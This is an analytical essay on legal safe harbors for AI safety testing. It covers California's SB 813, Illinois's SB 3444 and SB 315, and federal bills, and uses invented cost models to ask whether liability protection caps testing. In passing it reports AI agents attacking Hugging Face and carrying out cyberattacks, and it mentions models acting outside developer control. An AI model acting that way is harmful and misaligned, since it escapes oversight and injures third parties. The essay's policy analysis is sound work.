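# Safe Harbors for AI Safety Testing: Does Legal Protection Turn the Required Tests into a Ceiling?

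## What a safe harbor for safety testing is, and why it might act as a ceiling

A safe harbor is a rule that protects a firm from some legal liability if the firm meets stated conditions. Legislators in California and the US Congress have proposed safe harbors for AI developers. Depending on the bill, a developer may have to run defined safety tests on its model, publish documents about the model's risks, or obtain a certificate from an outside body. In return, it gains some protection in lawsuits over harm the model caused. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, was looking for more state lawmakers to introduce bills of this kind, under which voluntary third-party panels would test models and applications.

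Testers look for dangerous abilities and unreliable behavior. They might check whether a model gives useful help to someone planning a cyberattack or building a biological weapon, or whether it can act outside its developer's control.

Supporters see the protection as a reward that encourages firms to run tests no law requires. Critics worry that if the listed tests are enough to keep a developer from paying damages, it will have less reason to run any others, and the minimum needed for protection will become the most that firms do. This outcome is called a compliance ceiling.

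Writers on AI policy also use "safe harbor" for other arrangements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026, glossary) models its safe harbor on regimes that can reduce penalties or grant immunity when an organization finds its own violations through an audit, discloses them promptly and corrects them. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) propose protecting outside researchers who test models from lawsuits and account suspensions by AI companies.

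### How a negligence claim works

Lawsuits over accidental harm are usually based on negligence, which is the failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take. The injured person (the plaintiff) has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and fell short of it, and that this caused an actual injury. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill". Negligence law has no fixed list of precautions, so a judge or jury decides afterwards what care was reasonable, given what the defendant knew and could have done.

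Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that a company can already cite its compliance with recognized practices as evidence of reasonable care. But *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that when AI companies publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks and promise to follow safety standards, they strengthen the case that those standards represent reasonable care, so a company that then neglects basic measures may be open to a negligence claim.

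Damages compensate victims, and the prospect of paying them gives a firm a reason to be careful. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on private certification of AI, treats these as the two primary effects of liability.

Some invented figures show how the incentive works. Suppose that an extra safety test costs a developer $2 million and would lower the chance of a $1 billion accident from 3 in 100 to 2 in 100. Expected harm falls by $10 million, five times the cost of the test, so a court that knew the figures would probably find it careless to skip the test. A developer that skips it then faces expected damages of $30 million (3 percent of $1 billion), while one that runs it owes nothing even if the accident happens, because it has taken reasonable care. Running the test is cheaper, provided that victims sue and can prove their case,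 and that the developer can pay.

Now suppose a safe harbor protects any developer that runs a specified set of other tests. The extra test still costs $2 million but no longer saves the developer anything in damages. Weaker protection would remove less of the incentive to run it.

### Four grades of protection

Immunity is the strongest form of protection. If the developer met the conditions, an injured person cannot recover damages for the covered harm, even if the developer was careless. One example is the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced in 2025. In the bill text on Congress.wiki, a developer that qualifies "shall be immune from civil liability" for its product's errors. According to The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits*, the developer would have to disclose publicly how its system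 works, and it would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or engaged in misconduct.

An affirmative defense is a set of facts that, if the defendant proves them, defeats a claim that would otherwise succeed. The March 2025 version of California's SB 813 contained one. A defendant could defeat a claim for personal injury or property damage by proving that the model or application held certification from a state-designated private body at the time of the injury. The only exception was intentional misconduct. This defense is formally weaker than immunity because the defendant carries the burden of proof, but a certificate is easy to prove, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee described the result as near total immunity.

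Amendments that the bill's author accepted in April 2025 would have created a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. A court would have treated this as true until someone produced admissible evidence against it. The plaintiff in a negligence case already has to prove carelessness, so a presumption this easy to rebut changes less than it may seem to. It would matter most when the plaintiff has little evidence, for instance because the company holds the relevant records.

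Under the weakest grade, the court decides and may weigh compliance as evidence alongside everything else. SB 813 took this form when it became law in September 2026. In the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit of a system to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Negligence law already treated compliance in much the same way.

In the worked example, immunity or the affirmative defense would remove the developer's legal reason to run the $2 million test. The presumption would leave most of that reason in place, because a plaintiff who could show that the developer had considered the test and skipped it would still have a good case. If compliance were only evidence, almost all of that reason would remain.

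### Floor and ceiling

A floor is a requirement that firms must meet, but meeting it doesn't protect them from liability if more care was reasonable. Speed limits work this way, since a driver who stays under the limit in thick fog can still be negligent. A strong safe harbor keeps the requirement but removes liability for failing to go beyond it. Firms may then stop at the requirement, or they may do more for other reasons, such as customers' trust or the views of their own staff.

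In April 2025, the Judiciary Committee compared SB 813 with SB 1047, an earlier California bill on powerful AI models that the governor had vetoed. The committee thought SB 1047 would have created a floor, though one that many people thought too high, while SB 813 was "setting a ceiling, asking developers to do just enough to achieve and maintain certification". Its analysis supports this with reasoning and hypothetical cases, not evidence of how firms have behaved. In one hypothetical, a company buys a certified application for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. A pedestrian dies, and the family can't sue the company or the developer.

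The Committee also argued that companies using a certified model would have had a reason not to investigate its dangers. Only intentional misconduct would have forfeited the protection, and an investigation might produce proof that they knew about the dangers. On this account, a safe harbor could go beyond holding testing at the minimum and discourage the monitoring that companies now carry out after release.

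Gabriel Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, had raised a related objection a year earlier to the bill that the Committee later called a floor. Weil, who teaches tort law at Touro Law, was writing about the May 2024 version, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and models expected to perform similarly. Developers had to either rule out on reasonable grounds that a model had certain hazardous capabilities or adopt safeguards: cybersecurity protections, a "kill switch", voluntary federal standards and industry best practices, and a written protocol giving reasonable assurance against critical harm.

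Weil called these rules reasonable, but he objected that nobody yet knows how to make such systems safe, so some risk remains even after a developer adopts every listed precaution. If developers pay only when they omit a listed precaution, they don't pay for harm from that remaining risk, and they have little reason to invent new precautions. It is also very hard to prove that a safety plan was inadequate when no better one existed at the time. He therefore argued for strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system causes however careful it was.

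In the worked example, a 2 in 100 chance of a $1 billion accident remains after the developer runs the extra test, which is $20 million of expected harm. Victims bear that harm under negligence, but the developer bears it under strict liability, so it would gain by finding a new test that brought the chance down to 1 in 100.

Weil's argument therefore also counts against relying on negligence, which lets a developer off once it has done what a court considers reasonable. A safe harbor can let a developer off for doing even less, because the legislature's list may fall short of what a court would have found reasonable. Weil and Arnold wrote in 2025 that offering protection in exchange for relatively light measures, such as transparency and third-party verification, would be historically unusual and would greatly reduce companies' incentives to do anything not expressly required. *From Principles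 to Rules* (2024) similarly argues that, in regulation generally, prescribing safety measures discourages developers from investing in new ones, even though developers are best placed to invent them. It adds that market pressure will probably lead developers to underinvest in safety, so leaving them unregulated would not solve the problem.

### The case for a clear condition

The worry about ceilings depends on liability working roughly as it does in the worked example, and Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives good reasons to doubt that it does. Most cases are dismissed or settled and very few reach trial, so courts seldom establish the facts or set precedents that other firms could use to learn what care requires. When cases do reach a jury, awards for similar harms can differ strikingly. Roughly half of the money goes to victims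 and the rest to lawyers and administration, whereas Ball cites an estimate that 85 percent goes to victims under the federal program that compensates people for vaccine injuries without a lawsuit. By the 1980s, uncertainty about liability had left vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers and day-care providers struggling to buy insurance at all.

Ball expects AI to make these problems worse. Judges and juries with no particular expertise would set the first standards of care for frontier AI, in whatever order accidents occurred. Plaintiffs would also tend to sue the richest company in the chain. His example is Manus, a Chinese startup's AI agent that ran on models from Alibaba and the US developer Anthropic. He argues that if Manus had caused harm, Anthropic would have been the easiest target regardless of its share of the blame.

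Under Ball's voluntary alternative, a developer that meets a private body's heightened standard of care and passes its yearly checks gains protection from claims over users' misuse of its models. It loses that protection if it acts recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* similarly defends the early version of SB 813 as a predictable framework that would encourage companies to adopt safety practices. If vague liability currently leads developers to take little care, a definite requirement could lead them to take more. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, which sponsored SB 813 and hoped to become one of the certifying bodies, though he states that the paper's views are his own.

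Weil's article also concedes that liability has a limit. An AI accident could do so much damage that full compensation would bankrupt the developer, and liability gives a firm no incentive to prevent losses it could never pay for.

According to a critique in The Dispatch, the safe harbor gives developers a reason to seek a certificate only to the extent that they fear the courts. But liability may already be making those developers careful, and protection would weaken that effect.

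Ball's case can survive this objection only if firms fear liability but don't expect more care to reduce it. A developer might fear a ruinous verdict and still believe that extra testing would do little to avert it, because outcomes depend on the jury and on who has money. That developer would pay for a certificate but not for more care. The disagreement comes down to how closely the outcomes of lawsuits track carelessness. The closer the link, the more a safe harbor weakens the incentive to be careful.

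Weakening the protection does not solve the problem. Ball acknowledges that legislators could offer a rebuttable presumption instead of a full safe harbor, and that some companies might then decline to take part.

### Three claims that evidence can test

The worry about ceilings combines three predictions about conduct, all of which appear in some form in the Committee's analysis. Some could be true while others are false. For example, a firm might choose a strict certifier and still stop testing the day it receives the certificate, or a lenient certifier's clients might test far more than it requires.

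One prediction is that firms will do only the minimum required for protection. Evidence for it would include firms dropping unlisted tests or cutting safety spending after they gained protection, or injuries rising after legislators granted it. Bunching, a cluster of firms or products just above a threshold, would also support the prediction, since it suggests that the threshold determines how much effort firms make. But a cluster can form either because firms that used to do more cut back to the threshold or because firms that used to do less improved to meet it, and the second is a success for the rule. Only a record of what the firms did before can show which happened. Evidence against the prediction would include firms testing well past the requirement after gaining protection, or injury rates that did not rise.

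Certifier shopping is when a firm chooses the certifier it expects to be most lenient. The Committee feared a "race to the bottom", in which certifiers lower their standards to attract clients. Signs of this would be firms that leave a certifier after a bad report, or products that pass with the certifier their maker chose and then fail a second test by someone with no stake in the result. A high pass rate is weak evidence by itself, because the certifier may have careful clients. The most informative comparison is between certifiers that firms picked and certifiers that an outsider assigned to them. If both report the same results, shopping is not doing much damage.

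Paper compliance means producing the required documents without reducing the risk they describe. A sign of it would be that firms produce more certificates and reports while accident rates or independent test results do not improve. *Catastrophic Liability*, by contrast, concludes from case studies of nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity that comprehensive safety records improve oversight. Evidence for that conclusion would include cases in which a required document led a firm to delay a launch or repair a fault, or a fall in harm after firms began keeping records. Counts of reported incidents can mislead in either direction. For example, a firm that starts keeping records will report more incidents even if nothing has become more dangerous.

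Much of the evidence on all three comes from fields other than AI, where a certificate often gives a firm something other than protection from lawsuits, such as permission to sell a product or a label to display. Shopping and empty paperwork can arise under any of these arrangements, since a firm that wants a certificate for any purpose has a reason to want it cheaply. Evidence about stopping at the minimum applies less directly to safe harbors, because a firm whose certificate only lets it sell a product can still be sued for doing no more than the certificate required.

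## What the AI bills require and what they protect

The state bills do not list the tests a developer must run to earn protection, as the legislature in the worked example did. California's SB 813 left the choice of tests to private certifiers, and Illinois's SB 3444 left it to the developer seeking protection. The height of any ceiling would therefore depend on which tests the certifiers and developers chose and how far each bill constrained them.

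### SB 813 as a certification bill

Under the March 2025 version of SB 813, California's attorney general would have designated private certifiers called multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs). Later versions call them independent verification organizations (IVOs). According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an applicant for designation had to submit a plan for checking that developers exercised "heightened care" and followed best practices. The plan had to cover cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; malign persuasion; and models that act autonomously or leak out of their developer's control. It also had to state how long a certificate would last and how large a model update would require a new one.

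The bill set no minimum on any of these points. The attorney general could judge a plan but not modify it, and had to designate at least one certifier. Each certifier would audit its own independence from the AI industry. The attorney general could revoke a designation if, for example, the certifier systematically departed from its plan or a certified model caused significant harm. But the Committee found no provision for monitoring certifiers other than through their own reports.

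"Heightened care" sounds stricter than the reasonable care that negligence law requires, and a certifier that enforced it might have made developers test more than they otherwise would. But the bill didn't define the phrase, so a certificate could have stood for much more or much less care than a court would expect. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, listed the phrase among several terms that it said lacked objective criteria.

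The affirmative defense covered anyone sued over a certified model, including companies that bought it and people who used it, so in the Committee's self-driving example, both the developer and the car company would have escaped liability. Under the bill, the only consequence was that the certifier could lose its designation. The Committee also imagined a certified companion chatbot that encourages users to kill themselves. The victims' families could not have sued under SB 243, a separate chatbot bill.

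Three advocacy groups, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy (CITED), the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity, wrote to the Committee about a more extreme case, in which an armed AI drone accidentally brings down an airliner. The defense depended on whether the model was certified when the injury occurred, so the groups pointed out that the developer would keep its protection even if the attorney general was already taking action against the certifier and the certifier had begun withdrawing the certificate. They wanted legislators to regulate AI directly, like other potentially dangerous products.

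The Consumer Attorneys of California, an association of plaintiffs' lawyers, argued that the defense would be unnecessary if certifiers did their job, because a company that followed a good standard could already cite it in court as evidence of care. If the standard was poor, the association said, injured people would unjustly lose their claims because of the certifier's failure. This is a strong objection to a complete defense, but it does not address the cost and unpredictability of proving reasonable care to a jury, which is Ball's main reason for protection in his similar proposal.

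Fathom estimated that only a handful of organizations, including itself, had the expertise to qualify as certifiers. CITED and its allies doubted that any organization except Fathom could qualify. If there were only one certifier, developers could not switch to a more lenient one, but the certifier would probably depend on a few large AI companies for its income.

Some academics and civil society experts also supported the bill, arguing that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies to regulate and that independent experts could update their standards faster. TechNet, a technology trade association, opposed it. It wanted California to use established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization and feared that certifiers would exclude people with industry expertise. The objections that the Committee quotes from TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce concern who would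 write the standards and how clear they would be. Since the bill was voluntary and offered near total immunity, their opposition suggests that in 2025 the industry either did not greatly fear lawsuits or feared the new standards more. If so, a safe harbor might have attracted fewer developers than its supporters hoped.

### How the protection shrank

In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption of due care and to limit the protection to developers. In the self-driving example, the pedestrian's family could have sued the car company under the ordinary rules, and could have sued the developer if they had evidence that it was careless. The amendments also required the attorney general to set baseline requirements for certifiers' plans and to write rules on conflicts of interest, including disclosure of donors and of revenue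 from certification.

The presumption did not last either. A Senate floor analysis of the January 5, 2026 version describes a state commission and IVOs in place of the earlier scheme. Bill summaries on Digital Democracy, the news organization CalMatters' legislative database, show no liability presumption from that version onward.

A June 2026 version of the bill addressed the ceiling problem differently. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the proposed commission would publish two kinds of standard. A "minimum compliance standard" would show whether a system met California law, and an "advanced safety standard" would show whether it substantially exceeded the law and followed emerging best practices. IVOs would be the auditors qualified to assess systems against the advanced standard. A developer that tested beyond the legal minimum could have proved it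 to customers but would have gained no protection in court. Legislators removed the commission and both standards before the bill became law.

The law also leaves audits voluntary, as California had done before. The Assembly committee listed several earlier bills that lost an independent audit requirement before they passed, including SB 53 on frontier models and SB 243 on companion chatbots. SB 53 became the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. In a letter about AB 1405, a companion bill on auditors, the Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups described AI auditing as "virtually non-existent", with no standard procedures and no robust rules of professional conduct. The trade groups had an interest in avoiding audits, but their point also counts against an early safe harbor, because in 2025 SB 813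 would have given near total immunity based on certificates from a profession that barely existed.

### What an audit is worth under the signed law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls it a voluntary framework that takes effect on January 1. According to the text on GovBuddy, the state's Government Operations Agency must write the criteria for IVOs by January 1, 2028. An IVO may accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result. Companies don't have to hire an IVO, and failing to meet one of the identified standards doesn't by itself make them liable.

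The clause that makes an audit relevant evidence in a lawsuit refers only to "the fact that an audit has been performed" and does not require that the system passed. It also doesn't specify which side the audit favors, so a developer could present a clean report as evidence of care, and a plaintiff could present a report whose warnings the developer ignored. A legal summary on Mondaq calls the exact meaning of "relevant to, but not conclusive of" unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

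AB 1405 makes audit reports more useful to both sides. According to Mondaq, each report must list deficiencies, steps to remedy them and the audit's limitations, and describe whether the company followed its own safety standards. The auditor must keep the report and its supporting documents for at least ten years. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls that a company needs to comply with California law. They may not review their own earlier work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity.

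A thorough audit might uncover a danger that the developer can fix, but if the developer doesn't fix it, the audit report could help a plaintiff prove negligence. A developer might respond by fixing more dangers, choosing a narrower audit, or skipping the audit. Nobody can obtain IVO status yet, so there is no record of how developers behave under the law.

### Executive Order N-9-26 and the November recommendations

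On September 18, nine days after signing the bill, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26. Mondaq reports that the order moved some deadlines in the two laws forward by about a year. The agency must now publish the criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027. The order also required the agency to convene experts and recommend changes to state law by November 16, 2026.

Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists four proposals for the experts to study. Frontier AI companies might have to:

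- host a designated IVO inside their laboratories, to conduct regular audits and evaluations;
- have their safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments verified to standards that an IVO considers adequate;
- build an emergency shutoff, or "kill switch", that an IVO would test on an ongoing basis;
- report loss-of-control incidents such as the recent attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

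None of this bound developers immediately. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) notes that the order did not require anyone to install a kill switch, and that Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a similar requirement, two years earlier.

The governor's office has released the recommendations in a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying the Anadolu news agency, dates the report to November 16, two days before its release. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order a model shut down immediately in an emergency and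 cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI. UA.News adds that licensed IVOs would turn the standards into testing procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. The recommendations have no legal force until legislators act on them.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports another proposal that bears on certifier shopping, under which the state would consider assigning auditors itself instead of letting AI companies choose them. Rif Saurous of the auditing nonprofit METR had told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies because they want to keep working with them. His remark is informative because he works for an auditor, but it does not identify any report that an auditor softened.

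The published summaries of the report don't mention protection from lawsuits. SB 813 originally offered protection because certification was voluntary, and a state that makes testing mandatory has less need to reward it. Developers would still be exposed to lawsuits like the one that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI in the week the report came out. CalMatters reports that Bonta wants to hold the company liable for cyberattacks that its agents carried out.

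### Illinois SB 3444: immunity in exchange for documents

Under Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and it published both a safety and security protocol, which describes how it assesses and reduces risk, and a transparency report on the particular model. The bill has no role for a certifier.

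The protection covers only critical harms. A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. It must also involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model that had no meaningful human intervention and would be a crime if a person did it. A developer whose model injured 20 people could still be sued for negligence. It seems that a developer whose model helped a human hacker do $2 billion of damage could be too, because a person directed the attack.

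A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computational operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. For developers of such models, the bill would have removed negligence liability for the kinds of accident that most concern people who call for safety testing. Weil points out that liability can't deter losses a company could never pay for. That applies to the largest of these accidents, but a wealthy developer could pay for a $1 billion accident, so the bill would have removed an incentive that works for accidents of about that size.

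#### The protocol

The protocol must include a "high-level summary" of seven things:

- the tests that the developer uses to assess the risk of foreseeable critical harms;
- the thresholds at which it considers a model a critical risk, how it will decide whether a model has reached one, and an illustrative summary of actions it may then take;
- its safeguards, and how it assesses whether they work;
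- whether and how it will use outside parties to assess risks or safeguards;
- its cybersecurity practices, including how it protects unreleased models from theft;
- how it will monitor for and respond to critical harm, if it deploys the model itself;
- how it decides that a model's new risks call for additional assessment.

The developer writes its own thresholds, and the bill contains no standard for judging whether they are too high. The developer also doesn't have to commit to a response, since the summary covers only what it "may" do when a model crosses a threshold. A developer that uses no outside testers satisfies the fourth item by disclosing that it uses none.

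The developer keeps its immunity only if it followed the protocol "prior to the release" of the model. It must also describe how it will monitor the model after release, but its immunity doesn't depend on doing that monitoring. The certification version of SB 813 was stricter, because a certifier had to withdraw certificates from models that no longer met its requirements.

#### The shortcuts

In the transparency report, the developer must name the model, summarize its assessment results and describe how it addressed any risks it found. The developer may redact both documents to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information. No public body receives an unredacted copy, so nobody outside the company could check whether a redaction hid a trade secret or an embarrassing result.

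A developer can skip both documents if it doesn't reasonably foresee a material difference, in capabilities or in the risk of critical harm, between the new model and a frontier model it has already evaluated in a similar way. This makes sense for minor updates, and requiring a comparison with a model the developer actually evaluated limits how much small changes can add up without new tests. But the waiver depends on what the developer foresees before testing the new model, and a developer that tests less has less reason to foresee a difference.

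The bill also provides other ways to comply. A developer that already has a similar protocol qualifies if it agrees to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers codes of practice. It also qualifies if it signs an agreement that gives a federal agency access to its models for evaluation and lets the government release information about models that are already public. Such an agreement could lead to better tests than the developer would run by itself, but the developer gains immunity by signing it, whatever the agency later finds. The developer must certify to the Illinois attorney general that the agreement exists. A false certification violates the act, but the bill sets no penalty.

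Finally, a developer counts as compliant if it already complies with another state's "substantially similar" framework for frontier models. If a court had decided that California's SB 53 was similar enough, large developers would have gained immunity in Illinois by publishing documents that California already required. The safe harbor would then have weakened those companies' reason to do more without prompting any new testing or disclosure.

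#### The cheapest way to qualify

A developer determined to spend as little as possible could probably meet the requirements with a protocol of a page or two. The protocol could state that before each release the developer asks the model questions about biology, chemistry and nuclear physics and gives it a short hacking exercise. A model would count as a critical risk if the developer's own staff judged that it had given complete instructions for a weapon or finished the exercise unaided. The developer might then delay the release or add filters. The remaining items would take a sentence each: the developer blocks dangerous requests and tries out a sample of them, uses no outside testers, restricts access to its model files, reads user complaints, and lets senior managers decide when more assessment is needed.

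The transparency report could consist of the model's name and a statement that the model stayed below both thresholds, so no further steps were necessary. If the developer had run the tests as described, it would be immune from liability for a catastrophe that those tests could never have predicted, unless a court found that it had acted recklessly. A plaintiff could argue that such a thin document isn't a real protocol for managing risk, but the bill gives judges no standard for deciding whether a protocol is adequate.

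Recklessness generally means knowing about a serious risk and disregarding it. This exception improves on the March 2025 version of SB 813, which protected reckless developers too. A developer that released a model after its own tests showed that the model could help build a weapon might well lose its immunity. A developer that never ran such tests would be less likely to lose it. In the worked example, a developer that had calculated the benefit of the $2 million test and skipped it might look reckless, while one that had never made the calculation would look only careless, which the bill protects.

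OpenAI backed SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it. The bill's outcome is unclear, but the frontier AI law Illinois enacted in 2026 was a different one, SB 315.

### Illinois SB 315: mandatory audits

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, with public support from OpenAI and Anthropic. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with California and New York laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The California Assembly committee considering SB 813 reported that SB 315 largely mirrors California's SB 53 but adds a yearly audit by an independent third party.

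The law applies to developers of large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must write, publish, follow and annually update a framework covering how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, their cybersecurity and their internal use of models. Auditors get access to all the materials they reasonably need. The auditors' reports must describe any material deviation from the law's requirements, assess the company's internal controls in detail and disclose conflicts of interest. State officials can see the reports, and the developer must publish high-level summaries of the findings.

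An SB 315 audit mainly checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following the framework that the developer wrote, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass. But the Assembly committee's account lists no protection from lawsuits in return for passing. A victim could still argue that a reasonable developer would have written a better framework, and the audit could help by recording where the developer fell short. SB 315 therefore sets a floor, whereas SB 3444 would have given developers immunity for a similar set of documents, without any audit.

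The table compares the state bills with the RISE Act, the federal immunity bill from 2025.

| Bill | What the developer does | Effect in a lawsuit | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | Holds a certificate from a designated private body at the time of the injury | Complete defense for any defendant against claims of personal injury or property damage | Intentional misconduct |
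| SB 813, April 2025 amendments | Holds the same kind of certificate | Presumption that the developer took due care | Admissible evidence to the contrary; no benefit for other defendants |
| SB 813, as signed in September 2026 | May commission an audit to an identified standard | Audit counts as relevant evidence | Court decides how much weight it deserves |
| SB 3444 | Publishes a protocol, follows it until release and publishes a transparency report, or qualifies by a shortcut | Immunity for critical harms | Intent or recklessness; smaller harms remain subject to ordinary law |
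| SB 315 | Publishes and follows a framework and undergoes a yearly audit | No protection reported | Applies only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| RISE Act | Discloses publicly how its system works | Immunity for the product's errors | Recklessness or misconduct |

### Federal proposals in late 2026

The leading federal proposals of 2026 also rely on outside auditors but would give developers a different kind of protection. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. As the Assembly committee describes it, a federal center would license IVOs, and large frontier developers would have to retain one twice a year. The IVO would assess whether the developer's framework was adequate and whether the developer complied with the law. This goes further than the compliance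 audit in SB 315, because a weak framework could itself lead to a bad report.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. One clause would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. This is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. On the reported wording, the clause would still let victims sue for negligence.

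Preemption can also put a ceiling on what state legislators may require. Under the July text, a state that considered the federal audits too weak could not have required better ones. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised version with "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal act. The full text has not appeared. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Utah Representative Doug Fiefia objecting to a three-year preemption provision in a proposed "Frontier AI Act": "Three years is a lifetime in AI". Fiefia withdrew his own Utah bill earlier in 2026 and plans to reintroduce it. The bill would require companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems.

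Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill and shared it with members of Congress. According to the law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would have to test their models for serious risks, and outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would review them regularly. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to report it. The department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that a near-term disaster was foreseeable, one that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but Baker Botts mentions no immunity from lawsuits.

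Other drafts would increase developers' legal exposure. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. In October, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Democrats won control of both chambers in November, but the law firm Crowell & Moring says in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that divided government makes the scope and timing of any legislation uncertain.

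## What economic models predict

Economists analyze rules like these by asking which level of care costs a firm least. In the simplest model, a developer chooses an effort x, such as the amount of safety testing it does before release, to minimize

c(x) + q × p(x) × H

Here c(x) is the cost of effort x, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that effort, H is the harm an accident would cause, and q is the share of that harm the developer expects to pay for. Under full liability, q is 1. It is lower if some victims don't sue, if some lose in court, or if the harm exceeds what the developer owns.

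### A worked example

The table uses invented figures for an accident that would do $1,000 million of harm.

| Effort level | Cost of effort ($m) | Chance of an accident | Expected harm ($m) | Cost plus expected harm ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 5 | 6% | 60 | 65 |
| 2 | 12 | 4% | 40 | 52 |
| 3 | 22 | 2.5% | 25 | 47 |
| 4 | 40 | 2% | 20 | 60 |

A developer under full liability bears the whole amount in the last column, so it chooses level 3. Level 4 would cost another $18 million and prevent only $5 million of expected harm, so level 3 is also the best choice for society.

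Suppose the legislature grants immunity to any developer that reaches level 1. The developer's cheapest option is then to spend $5 million and owe nothing, so it drops the other $17 million of safety work. This is the compliance ceiling that critics predict, and it raises the chance of an accident from 2.5 to 6 percent.

If reaching level 1 only halves the damages, the developer's total cost is $35 million at level 1, $32 million at level 2 and $34.5 million at level 3, so it chooses level 2. A rebuttable presumption might have roughly this effect if it made lawsuits half as likely to succeed.

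The result changes when liability is already weak. Suppose victims recover damages only one time in five. Without a safe harbor, the developer now chooses level 1, which costs it $17 million in effort and expected damages, compared with $20 million at either level 0 or level 2. If the legislature then grants immunity at level 2, the developer moves up to that level, where it spends $12 million and owes nothing, and the chance of an accident falls from 6 to 4 percent. Victims lose their right to compensation, but they are slightly better off as a group because their expected uncompensated losses fall from $48 million ($60 million of harm less $12 million in damages) to $40 million.

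The next table shows which effort level the developer chooses as liability becomes stronger and the condition for immunity becomes more demanding.

| Share of harm the developer expects to pay for | No safe harbor | Immunity at level 1 | Immunity at level 2 | Immunity at level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 100% | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

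A safe harbor lowers effort when it requires less than the developer would have done anyway, and raises effort when it requires somewhat more. If it requires much more, the developer turns down the protection. For example, a developer that expects to pay for 20 percent of the harm would rather stay at level 1 for $17 million than spend $22 million to earn immunity at level 3.

Immunity can also reduce victims' compensation without changing the developer's choice. In the 50 percent row, the developer chooses level 2 with or without immunity at that level, but with immunity the victims lose $20 million in expected damages.

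In this example, immunity at level 1 raises effort only if the developer expects to pay for between 5 and 12.5 percent of the harm. A protocol of a page or two would probably satisfy Illinois's SB 3444, which resembles a level 1 condition or perhaps something below it. Such a bill could improve safety only if developers expected lawsuits to cost them very little. Courts have so little experience with large accidents involving frontier AI that any estimate of q, the share of harm a developer expects to pay for, is close to a guess. Legislators need that estimate to tell whether a given condition would work as a ceiling.

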